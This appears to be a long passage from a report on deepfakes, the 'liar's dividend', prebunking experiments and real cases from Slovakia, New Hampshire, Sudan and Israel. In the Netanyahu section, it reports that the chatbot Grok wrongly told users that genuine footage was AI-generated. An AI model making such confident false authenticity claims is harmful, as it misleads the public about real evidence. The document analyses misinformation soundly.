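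The European decontextualization video comes closest to prebunking a deepfake, because Moonshot's definition of the technique includes AI-generated content presented without context. But the survey didn't test whether viewers could recognise such content. One of its manipulative items read "You see a peaceful photo with the headline 'Violent protest against the law!'". This text told participants that the photo was peaceful, whereas someone looking at a deepfake has to work out the equivalent fact alone. The video also slightly lowered people's confidence that they could detect decontextualization (d = −0.08), which might be a healthy response to fakes that nobody can spot by eye.

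The effect of the climate text faded slowly, which supports warning people about the content of a particular fake, as Ukraine did, when someone can predict it. The text refuted one specific claim and still had some effect after a month, while the game on six techniques had none that the researchers could detect. The comparison is loose because the two experiments measured different things.

A platform trial could test prebunking against deepfakes even if each user answers only one question. Researchers would randomly show people either a lesson or an unrelated advertisement, then show half of each group a genuine clip and the other half a fake one, and ask whether it was real. Discernment can be calculated from the groups' averages, so nobody would need to judge both kinds of clip. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gain in discernment, the trial would need at most about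 12,500 answers, or about 3,100 in each of the four groups. The YouTube trial collected 22,632. Detecting a 1.53-point gain would take about 134,000 answers, less than half the number the European campaign's quiz collected.

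## Experiments on real recordings called fake

Lessons about deepfakes may also help people who want to deny a genuine recording. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend and argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", because people who know how convincing fakes can be are readier to believe that a genuine tape is one. Ternovski's viewers doubted a genuine clip of Mitt Romney after a general warning, but this showed only half of the mechanism because the experiment included no denial of the clip.

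Chesney and Citron also described a second method, in which the accused person fabricates a recording that seems to contradict the accusation. They thought this was riskier because journalists or experts may expose the forgery. Calling a real tape fake requires no money or technical skill.

### Why common fakes make denials cheap

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this could work. Write p for a voter's belief that an accusation is true before any recording appears, g for the share of true scandals that produce a genuine recording, and k for the share of false accusations that produce a convincing fake. After seeing a recording, the voter should believe the accusation with probability

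belief = (p × g) ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × k)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 percent of accusations are true, a genuine recording surfaces for half of the true ones, and a convincing fake surfaces for 1 percent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 accusations, 300 are true, and 150 of those come with a genuine recording. The other 700 are false, and 7 of those come with a fake. A voter who sees a recording should be about 96 percent sure that the accusation is true (150 out of 157). If fakes surface for 20 percent of false accusations, there are 140 of them, and the voter should be only about 52 percent sure (150 out of 290).

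The voter's answer depends on how common they think fakes are. If fakes accompany a fifth of false accusations, 52 percent is the right answer, and the voter has lost information without making a mistake. If the true figure is still 1 percent and alarming news reports have persuaded the voter that it is 20 percent, the voter is wrong, and guilty politicians benefit.

The calculation so far leaves out the denial. Suppose that innocent politicians always deny a fake recording.

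| What the voter knows | Fakes for 1% of false accusations | Fakes for 20% of false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| A recording exists | 96% | 52% |
| The politician denies it, as half of guilty politicians would | 91% | 35% |
| The politician denies it, as every guilty politician would | 96% | 52% |

A denial helps a politician a lot when fakes are common but barely when they are rare. It helps only while some guilty politicians admit the truth. Once everyone denies everything, voters learn nothing from a denial, and a lying politician benefits only from the doubt that the spread of fakes had already created.

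*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation that includes detection software and digital signatures. It covers political recordings in general, and in one scenario 30 percent of them are synthetic. If a detector catches 70 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real recordings, a recording that passes has an 88 percent probability of being genuine. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes raises that to 96 percent. A detector that performs at chance, as most of those in Shykula's test roughly did, would leave the figure at 70 percent, the share of recordings that are genuine in this scenario.

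Some cameras can attach a signed record of when and how they made a recording, which a forger can't imitate. If 90 percent of genuine recordings carried one, a recording without a signature would have only a 69 percent chance of being genuine, even after passing the better detector. A politician could no longer plausibly deny signed footage, but people would have less reason than before to believe a waiter who filmed the politician on an old phone.

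All of this assumes that voters reason like statisticians, so it takes experiments to find out what a denial actually does.

### Four old scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, surveyed a total of 15,287 American adults in five surveys between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The politicians were two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin (*Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*). The researchers chose politicians who no longer held or sought office so that the experiment wouldn't affect real votes. Most participants read the story. In two of the surveys, some watched a clip of about ten seconds instead, and the text version was a transcript of that clip.

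Some participants then read a response from the politician, which the researchers had made up, and others read none. One denial said that "you can’t know what’s true these days with so much misinformation out there". Schiff and colleagues call this informational uncertainty. The other, which they call oppositional rallying, blamed political enemies. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* quotes a version in which the politician says that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and that supporters know who is on their side. Both denials drew on things real politicians had said. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, for example, had dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that anyone can forge anything these days.

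Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows the effect of each denial on the combined score, in standard deviations, compared with no response from the politician.

| Denial | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
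| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Two more surveys used only text. Across the four surveys with a no-response group, the average gains against text were 0.17 for informational uncertainty and 0.21 for oppositional rallying.

These effects are small by Cohen's benchmarks, though a politician would probably still value them after a single statement. In the first survey, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either denial.

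Schiff and colleagues had expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on members of the politician's own party, but it also raised support among independents and, by 0.17 standard deviations, among people from the opposing party. In November 2022, the share of the politician's own party who said they would support them rose from 23 to 40 percent after the informational uncertainty denial. Among opponents, the main change was that the share who strongly disagreed with supporting the politician fell from 72 to 55 percent, with many merely disagreeing instead. The change within the politician's own party could win votes, but the change among opponents probably wouldn't.

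### Why video held up better

Denials seem to have been much less effective against a ten-second video clip than against its transcript. In the February 2021 survey, the difference between text and video was statistically significant for both denials, but only barely (p = 0.048 and 0.041).

The Bayesian example predicts this result if people think video is hard to fake. Anyone can type a false quotation, so a reader of text is roughly in the position of the voter who expects many fakes. If viewers come to think video is just as easy to fake, denials should start to work about as well against video as they did against text. That is an inference from the theory. If it holds, the text results would be a better guide to the future than the video results.

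Part of the gap may come from the wording. The politician called the text story false and misleading but called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the deepfake claim may sound less plausible.

There is some evidence that the denials also raised support after a video. The supplement gives results for November 2022 without the donation question, which few people answer favourably whatever the politician says. On that measure, informational uncertainty raised support after a video by 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent interval about −0.04 to 0.17). The interval includes zero, but also a gain as large as the average gain against text. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.15. When the researchers combined the two denials, the gain against video was 0.11, which is statistically significant but less than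 half the 0.23 against text.

The video results are also old. People watched the clips in February 2021 and November 2022, before any of the video generators in Shykula's test came out. A viewer in 2021 had good reason to assume that nobody could fake plausible news footage. The finding that politicians gain little by calling a video a deepfake applies to that period, and the experiments need to be repeated before anyone relies on it now.

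### Does knowing about deepfakes help the liar?

Chesney and Citron's hypothesis concerns public education, which none of these surveys varied. The surveys do contain some indirect evidence, and it is mixed.

In the first survey, 22 percent of participants had not heard of deepfakes. By November 2022, when a denial first worked against video, only 8 percent had not. That fits the hypothesis that denials work better as more people learn about deepfakes, but other things had changed too. The later survey took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. It also used a different pool of participants, 96 percent of whom passed both attention checks, compared with 37 to 44 percent in the surveys from the other pool. The denial that worked was also the one that attacked opponents. The denial that relied directly on doubt about what is real still had no clear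 effect.

The evidence on individual differences is mixed. In the first survey, people with more media literacy gave the politician a slightly larger dividend, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the supplement, among people from the opposing party, oppositional rallying worked better on those *less* familiar with deepfakes. Both results come from exploratory subgroup analyses, where chance patterns are common.

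A direct test would randomly assign some people to a lesson on deepfakes, show everyone a genuine clip of a politician, and then show half of each group the politician's denial. The hypothesis predicts that the denial would help the politician more among people who had the lesson. Until someone runs that experiment, there is good evidence that denials can help politicians but little evidence that education makes denials more effective.

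### Support without disbelief

In theory, a denial works by making people doubt the recording or report. Schiff and colleagues expected this too, but denials had no clear effect on belief in the scandal in three of the four surveys that included a comparison group shown no response.

They suspected their question was ambiguous, since participants who "believed the story" might have meant the report or the politician's version. In the last survey they asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Without a response from the politician, 44 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent after the informational uncertainty denial and 35 percent after oppositional rallying. The share who chose the middle of the scale rose from 31 percent to 36 and 38 percent, respectively. So the denials moved some people from belief to uncertainty, but few to outright disbelief.

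Some participants who still believed the scandal became more willing to support the politician. This mirrors the results for fake recordings, where viewers who knew that John Carter's confession was fake still thought him guilty. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a denial may also signal that the politician is a fighter, or shares the voter's dislike of journalists. Supporters may only need something to say in the politician's defence. If so, proof that the recording is genuine would remove only part of the liar's dividend.

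In all four surveys, participants who read a denial trusted the media about as much as those who read no response, for both text and video. Trust was already low, with 23 to 33 percent of the no-response groups saying they trusted the media, and a single denial may be too weak to lower it further. A politician who repeats the charge for years might do more damage, but the experiments can't show that.

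### Denial, silence or apology

The gains might not depend on the claim of misinformation, since politicians lied about scandals long before anyone could fake a video. The October 2021 survey of 2,996 people tested this by comparing three responses to a text story: the informational uncertainty denial, a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation, and an apology modelled on one Murtha had made.

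The misinformation claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The flat denial won 0.05 more than the apology, a difference that could be chance. The misinformation claim's 0.06 advantage over the flat denial could also be chance (p = 0.17). Schiff and colleagues concede that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than the benefit liars have always gained. They also suggest that flat denials may work better now because audiences have doubts without being prompted.

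Trust in the media was 0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations lower after the two denials than after the apology. This doesn't conflict with the other surveys, because the apology probably raised trust by confirming that the reporters got the story right.

Informational uncertainty scored 0.17 higher than silence in one set of surveys and 0.10 higher than an apology in another, which suggests that an apology would score about 0.07 higher than silence. This estimate is rough because the participants differed, but it gives no sign that apologising for an offensive remark did any harm.

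#### Slurred speech

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as safe from denials as earlier results suggested. They noted that participants had found half of the clips in the American surveys somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe what they have come across before. Their own experiment, from early 2024, used footage that would be new to its viewers. The 182 participants, recruited in German and mostly students, each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician speaking with a slur and long pauses, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk.

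Half of the participants then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. On the second scale, 4 means undecided.

| Politician | Response | Leadership ability | Belief that the video was manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelan | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Phelan | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
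| Comey | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Comey | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The false claim raised leadership ratings by roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the gain over an apology in the American survey. It also made people more suspicious of a real video but didn't change their trust in the media.

Much of it may be the price of apologising, because nobody in this experiment saw the clip without a response. The measured gain is the sum of two effects:

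denial − apology = (denial − silence) + (silence − apology)

Participants rated Phelan 4.39 after a denial and 2.97 after an apology, a difference of 1.42 points. If people who read no response would have rated him 2.97, the denial raised his rating by the full 1.42 points. If they would have rated him 4.39, the denial had no effect and the apology lowered his rating by that much. The data fit either case and everything in between. Grohmann and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group that reads no response.

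An apology seems likely to have done a good deal of harm here, even though it didn't in the American surveys. The politicians in those surveys had plainly said the offensive words, so an apology could only soften them. Slurred speech has innocent explanations, such as illness, tiredness or a bad microphone, and the apology ruled them out.

Grohmann and colleagues estimated that suspicion of the video accounted for 0.20 of the total gain of 1.22 points, or about a sixth. They measured suspicion with a single question, a crude measure that tends to make such estimates too low. Still, the result also suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the belief that the clip was a deepfake.

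The ratings of the clips are the stronger evidence against the idea that video is safe from denials. Even people who had just read Phelan's apology for the video gave it an average rating of 4.09, slightly towards thinking it was manipulated. The researchers had put a definition of deepfakes above the question, which may have made people more suspicious. But viewers who can't decide whether footage is real, even after its subject has admitted to it, would be easy to persuade with a denial.

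The participants couldn't vote for either politician and had no party loyalty at stake. Texas voters might be harder to persuade because they know Phelan, or easier because they like him.

### Fact-checking a false denial

Correcting a false denial means persuading people that a report is true, the opposite of the usual task. Schiff and colleagues tested such a correction in their second survey. After the informational uncertainty denial, some participants read a short statement attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. It said that the politician disputed the story but had made the comments as first reported.

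Without the fact-check, the denial raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with no response. With the fact-check, the difference was −0.01, so the denial no longer raised support.

The result is encouraging but fragile. This survey had the smallest gain from informational uncertainty, and that gain was only borderline significant (standard error 0.045), so the fact-check had little to remove. The difference between the two groups is about twice its approximate standard error, so it is also borderline significant. The test would be worth repeating in a sample where the denial produces a gain of 0.2.

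The fact-check was also tested under easy conditions. It came straight after the denial and the politician did not reply to it, as real politicians can. The scandals were old and few people still cared about them. Participants read about the scandal as text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fact-check could restore belief in a genuine video that a politician has called a deepfake. A fact-checker can confirm a remark by finding other people who heard it, but authenticating a leaked clip may take the original file, a second camera angle or forensic tests whose results most viewers can't assess.

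#### When the fact-check is the lie

People generally trust the format of a fact-check, and liars can imitate it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It’s Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people in the Netherlands a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, speaking about the EU's climate programme. Some then read a bogus fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the climate lobby had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth.

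Either accusation made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, its credibility scored 4.37 out of 7 with no accusation, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Yet participants found the deepfake accusation rather unconvincing, rating it 3.30, against 4.04 for the accusation of inaccuracy. An accusation can apparently make a genuine video less credible even when people don't find the accusation very convincing.

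The damage was still there three days later, and few other results in the field have lasted beyond a single session. An accusation that came only after three days also did damage. People doubted the video, but their support for the climate programme Timmermans was discussing didn't change in any condition.

Two groups that had seen the same material in the first session already differed significantly in how credible they found it, so chance produced at least one gap of the kind the experiment was designed to detect. The deepfake accusation also clearly lowered credibility compared with only two of the three groups that had not yet read one. The general pattern is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

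This experiment had a comparison group with no accusation, so it avoids the problem in the slurred-speech experiment, which lacked a silent condition. It shows that a third party can discredit someone's genuine recording by calling it fake. The experiment doesn't measure a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because Timmermans had nothing to hide.

### Doubt that needs no denial

*Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that a politician's supporters can also deny real footage. Viewers sometimes doubt it even when nobody has denied it. In Barari's experiment, most Democrats didn't accept genuine footage of Barack Obama and the Russian president as real, although Obama hadn't disputed it. Viewers who liked Obama had a reason to doubt the footage, and deepfakes were well known enough to blame.

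Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, studied whether deepfakes themselves create doubt. They showed a large representative sample of people in the United Kingdom versions of a deepfake of Obama that had already drawn millions of views on Facebook and YouTube. More viewers were uncertain about the video than were deceived by it. Those who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less.

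Vaccari and Chadwick, writing for the website Good Authority, warn of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to careless sharing. Their experiment supports the first step, but the researchers could randomly assign people only to a video, not to feeling uncertain, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to feel unsure. Grohmann and colleagues' data are ambiguous in the same way. Participants who thought the genuine clip was manipulated trusted the media less (a correlation of −.20), although reading the deepfake claim had not lowered anyone's trust. Losing some trust in news on social media may be sensible, given how much of it is false. It becomes harmful if the distrust spreads to careful reporting, which is a separate question.

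A more recent experiment suggests that accurately labelling AI-generated videos may not prevent people from doubting authentic ones. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, had 100 people watch short videos in two phases. One group first saw realistic videos clearly labelled as AI-generated, while the other saw videos made by people. Everyone then watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos doubted the authentic ones more and felt less confident in their judgements.

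Labels are meant to protect genuine recordings by identifying AI-generated ones. In this experiment, the disclosure gave viewers no reason to feel deceived, but their suspicion still carried over to the next set of clips. A feed that mixes labelled AI videos with real ones could have the same effect every day, even without warning campaigns or politicians' lies.

The experiment had only 50 people in each group, though, so it could reliably detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation, and significant results from samples that small tend to exaggerate the effect. It tested for doubt minutes after people saw the AI videos, so it may have measured only a passing mood. The second phase contained no fakes, so the experiment couldn't measure how well people tell real from fake.

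None of these experiments tested denials of audio-only recordings. Schiff and colleagues used text and video, while Grohmann's team and Hameleers and Marquart used video. Leaked evidence is often audio-only, and listeners have fewer cues than viewers for judging whether a recording is real. Barrington's listeners often mistook real voices for AI even though no politician had suggested they were fake. The reasoning in the Bayesian example implies that a secretly taped conversation should be the easiest kind of genuine recording to deny.

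## Fakes and false denials in elections and wars

In an experiment, everyone meant to read a fact-check gets it, usually within seconds of the fake. Outside the laboratory, someone first has to notice the recording, establish that it is fake and tell the people who heard it. Real cases show how long that takes and who misses the correction, but they are poor evidence of what people believed afterwards.

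### A faked conversation before the Slovak election

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, as a 48-hour ban on campaigning and election coverage began, a two-minute clip started to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma settlements. The video showed two still photographs with subtitles. The conversation never took place, and the voices were AI-generated. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* reconstructs the day the clip appeared.

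| Time on 28 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:58 | Her newspaper, Denník N, posts a short statement that the clip is a hoax |
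| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings about the election |
| 21:51 | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook, publishes its analysis |

The denial came 53 minutes after the Facebook post, but nearly four hours after the clip first appeared in public. Explaining why the clip was judged fake took almost ten hours. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker, had no reliable tool for detecting cloned voices, so he consulted experts and listed the passages where the intonation sounded unnatural, as Kőváry Sólymos reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (2023). Barca heard about the posts from other experts, not from Meta, Facebook's owner.

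Barca put the total at more than 100,000 views, about half of them from Marček's posts, with another 30,000 from one post on Instagram. Facebook labelled the clip false the same day, but Marček still had it on his profile in November. Other platforms blocked or deleted copies after Slovakia's media regulator alerted them, while Telegram left them up.

Nobody knows how many of those viewers also saw a denial. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook's public pages and groups and found only about twenty posts that mentioned the fake, some of which debunked it. The clip had spread mostly through personal profiles, which the search tool didn't cover, and through chain emails.

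#### Did it decide the election?

Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9 percent of the vote. Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with just under 18 percent, although exit polls had put it ahead. Foreign newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake.

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call that idea reductive. They think the exit polls were wrong because distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters. The gap between the exit polls and the count is also no evidence that the fake changed votes. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so a fake that changed votes would have changed the exit polls too.

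The size of the lead also makes a decisive effect unlikely. About three million people voted, so the five-point lead was roughly 150,000 votes. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Even if all 130,000 counted views came from different voters, more than half of them would have had to switch. But the count leaves out emails and private messages, and De Nadal and Jančárik warn that private messaging makes the reach of any such fake hard to estimate.

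Other explanations for Fico's victory have better evidence. In *A Narrow Path to Victory*, Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025) used a survey from the days after the election and found a receptive audience for his promises of strong leadership and for policies aimed at particular groups. They also point out that Smer could govern only because a small partner cleared the threshold for entering parliament. A much smaller shift in votes could have decided whether that partner got in, but nobody has shown that the clip caused one. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the clip helped Fico by mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because data are lacking.

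The clip also matched what many Slovaks already suspected. In a survey described in CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, 53 percent thought the election could be manipulated, and some politicians had been warning of fraud since the spring. A fake that repeats a familiar story is easier to believe, but it can change fewer minds. All the relevant parties accepted the result, including one that narrowly missed entering parliament.

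Showing that the clip was fake did not reveal who had made it. The police first decided the clip wasn't persuasive enough to investigate. A prosecutor ordered them to try again, and in October 2024 they gave up because they couldn't trace the culprit. After Tódová complained, the prosecutor reopened the case. During the second inquiry, Marček told the police he didn't know what a deepfake was, and the administrator of a Facebook group insisted that the election had been rigged.

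### The cloned Biden call in New Hampshire

In January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Joe Biden's rival Dean Phillips, paid a street magician $150 to clone Biden's voice. On the evening of Sunday the 21st, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a contractor began phoning likely Democratic voters and playing a message in the cloned voice, which told them to "save your vote for the November election". By 7:12 p.m. the contractor had placed 9,581 calls, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer.

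Kramer had made the calls appear to come from a well-known local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden. He hoped this would make people pick up, but it also exposed him quickly. The first recipient called the Democrat back at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls had come in by 8. The Democrat left a dinner that night to start correcting the message and reported it to the state attorney general the next morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the call was fake.

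The attorney general's office also put out a notice that day, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). It warned that the voice appeared to be artificial and explained that voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Listeners needed both points, since someone could accept that Biden hadn't called and still be unsure about the voting rule.

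The correction arrived before the vote, but by press release and news report, whereas the fake had come by phone. In principle this was a rare chance to correct exactly the people who had been targeted, because the calling company had a list of every number it had dialled. But investigators first had to trace the calls through several companies, and the FCC did not send its warning letter to the phone carrier until 6 February, two weeks after the primary.

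Only a few individual accounts show what voters made of the call. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), three voters who later sued Kramer all realised that it wasn't Biden, and all voted. But people who sue over a fake call are unusually alert. One woman who rang the number back said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list.

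The calls can't have changed the winner. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won as a write-in candidate with more than 79,000 votes, against about 24,000 for Phillips (Abels, *Dean Phillips didn’t win the NH primary. He said so himself*, 2024). Even if every call had kept a different Biden voter at home, he would have lost fewer than 10,000 votes from a lead of about 55,000. Someone with the call list could estimate how many people the calls kept at home by comparing turnout among the people on it with turnout among similar Democrats who weren't, but no such comparison appears to exist.

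Identifying the caller took more than a month. The magician went public on 23 February and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the state charges, including voter suppression, after he testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). But the voters won their civil case by default because he never appeared in court, according to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs.

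### Sudan: judging the messenger

In both elections, much of the public would accept a denial from the person whose voice had been cloned. In a civil war, half the audience may distrust anything either side says. On 15 March 2024, Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording on X in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss operations against civilians with a deputy. Fact-checkers at Beam Reports, a Sudanese organisation, found that the recording was AI-generated.

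In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) classified 106 of the most-liked replies and found that 82.1 percent distrusted the post and 9.4 percent trusted it. Mohamed recorded up to three reasons for distrust per reply.

| Reason for distrust | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 37% |
| The post's claims don't fit the facts | 19.2% |
| The recording is real, but the post misrepresents it | 16.4% |
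| Support for al-Burhan | 15.1% |
| The recording is AI-generated | 10.3% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Mohamed describes the 10.3 percent as a share of comments, but the column adds up to 100, so it must be a share of reasons. The percentages fit a total of 146 reasons given in 87 distrustful replies. If that total is right, about 15 people mentioned AI, or one in six of those who distrusted the post.

The third row matters more, because about 24 people counted as distrustful had accepted the recording and objected only to Gould's description of it. They and the 10 people who trusted the post wrote roughly a third of the replies, and took the cloned voice to be genuine or didn't question it. The 9.4 percent figure therefore greatly understates how many people believed the recording was authentic.

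Mohamed concludes that political loyalty mattered more than any skill at spotting fakes, and warns that the same people could fall for a fake that suited their side. That seems right for people who simply supported al-Burhan, but it is less clear for the rest. When fakes have no visible flaws, teachers recommend checking who posted a recording and whether the surrounding claims are accurate. Some people did notice that Gould had wrongly called al-Burhan the head of the Muslim Brotherhood. But distrust of a source can also be prejudice, and the reply Mohamed quotes as an example attacks Gould's "Jewish media friends".

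Mohamed sampled the most-liked replies, so the sample leans towards popular opinions among people who argue about politics on X. It leaves out anyone who believed the recording but didn't reply.

Corrections in Sudan also reach far fewer people than the fakes do. Fact-checks appear online, while rumours also spread by word of mouth to households with little internet access. People can also lose track of the fact that a recording is fake as it spreads. In March 2024 someone faked a recording of the militia leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (known as Hemedti), the army's main enemy, plotting with civilian politicians. It had been declared AI-generated, but people later passed it on as authentic, and national television promoted it.

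### Genuine recordings called fake

People in Sudan have also dismissed real recordings as fake. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of his conversation with two other men was AI-generated, arguing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. The experiments on false denials did not test audio recordings of private conversations like this one.

Mohamed examined 105 popular replies to Ardol's denial and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust and two accepted it. Many said that no AI could produce three people talking over one another, with inside jokes and background noise. Some thought Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to fake. The first argument was good in 2023 but weakens as voice cloning improves. The second will still help people reject false denials from minor politicians, but not from presidents. The replies don't show whether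 Ardol's supporters were privately reassured by the denial, as many participants in the American experiments were.

#### Counting Netanyahu's fingers

Unlike Ardol's listeners, who had a motive to believe the tape, many people in March 2026 had a motive to disbelieve footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel was at war with Iran, and rumours were spreading that an Iranian strike had killed him. When he gave a press conference on 12 March, viewers spotted what looked like a sixth finger on his right hand. The clip drew millions of views, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026).

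Tuquero (2026), writing for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, rejected the claim the next day. BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, explains that the "finger" was the bulge of his palm below the little finger. But on the same day as PolitiFact's article, Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. The café published its own photographs of the visit within hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *Looks Like AI*. Grok reportedly called the café video AI-generated as well (IBTimes UK, *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*, 2026). The next day Netanyahu posted another video, of himself chatting with people outdoors, and PolitiFact found people who still doubted both videos.

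Netanyahu gained nothing from the claim that his own video was fake, so this was not a case of the liar's dividend. The doubters counted fingers, a popular tip for spotting AI images, and the tip failed on a real hand. The episode shows the limits of answering doubt about a video with another video. The café's photographs were better evidence because they came from someone else, though a determined sceptic could call those fake too.

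The number of people who doubted the videos is unknown because reporters quoted doubters but didn't survey the audience. The closest figure comes from Sudan, where the army's supporters claimed for months that Hemedti was dead and that every video of him was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a Beam Reports survey that included 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death. Only 52.6 percent of them believed it was real. That share would probably be higher in peacetime and for a less hated man.

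Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Canadian group Citizen Lab, thinks checking everything is "incredibly exhausting" and more than many people can manage, according to Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). The group had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Viewers who had heard about that campaign had a sensible reason to be wary of videos that favoured Israel, even though the ones they doubted were real.

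#### The White House window

In September 2025 a video spread that seemed to show someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. The president's press office told reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance, which in effect confirmed the footage was real. When asked about the video soon afterwards, Donald Trump said it was probably AI.

Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, weigh two options for a politician who wants to disown a genuine recording. A personal denial gets the most attention but can backfire if someone exposes the lie, while a denial by staff or anonymous supporters is safer but gets less attention. Trump denied the video personally, although the staff had already confirmed it. The contradiction made his denial easy to refute, but this did Trump little harm because the bag wasn't scandalous. The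 episode is therefore weak evidence of what a denial would achieve in a real scandal, where the staff would presumably repeat the president's version.

Experts sometimes settle a dispute only in part. Goldstein and Lohn mention an Indian politician who said in 2023 that embarrassing audio clips were AI-generated. The research teams that examined the clips agreed that at least one was authentic, so the politician could still dispute the others. Goldstein and Lohn also note that a recording stays the same while the methods for examining it improve, so experts may become surer over time, though this helps historians more than voters.

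### Which fakes become cases

Every fake described here is known because somebody caught it. A cloned voice that fooled a few hundred members of a private group would not appear in any list of cases if none of them checked it. The most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing, so known cases make fakes look clumsier, and corrections quicker, than they are.

Known cases can also mislead in the other direction, because journalists write about the dramatic ones. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examined synthetic images across platforms instead of famous examples. Most of the images reached small audiences and came from accounts with few followers. Realistic fabrications were relatively rare but drew more engagement than most of the political categories. A count like this is a better guide to what an ordinary voter sees, but it leaves out cloned voices, and it too misses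 any fakes the researchers didn't recognise.

People also weren't randomly assigned to see these recordings. Those who followed Harabin on Telegram probably already leaned towards Fico's side. If 70 percent of them had voted for Smer, against 20 percent of other Slovaks, we could not attribute that gap to the clip. Only a control group could separate the clip's effect from its viewers' existing leanings. Corrections have the same problem, because people who read an AFP fact-check probably trusted AFP already.

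### Labels, notes and the duty to disclose

Facebook's label on the Slovak clip depended on an outside fact-checker and came only after the clip had been on the site for hours. In Sudan, Beam Reports is the only organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme. The fact-checkers Mohamed interviewed found X less cooperative than Meta or YouTube.

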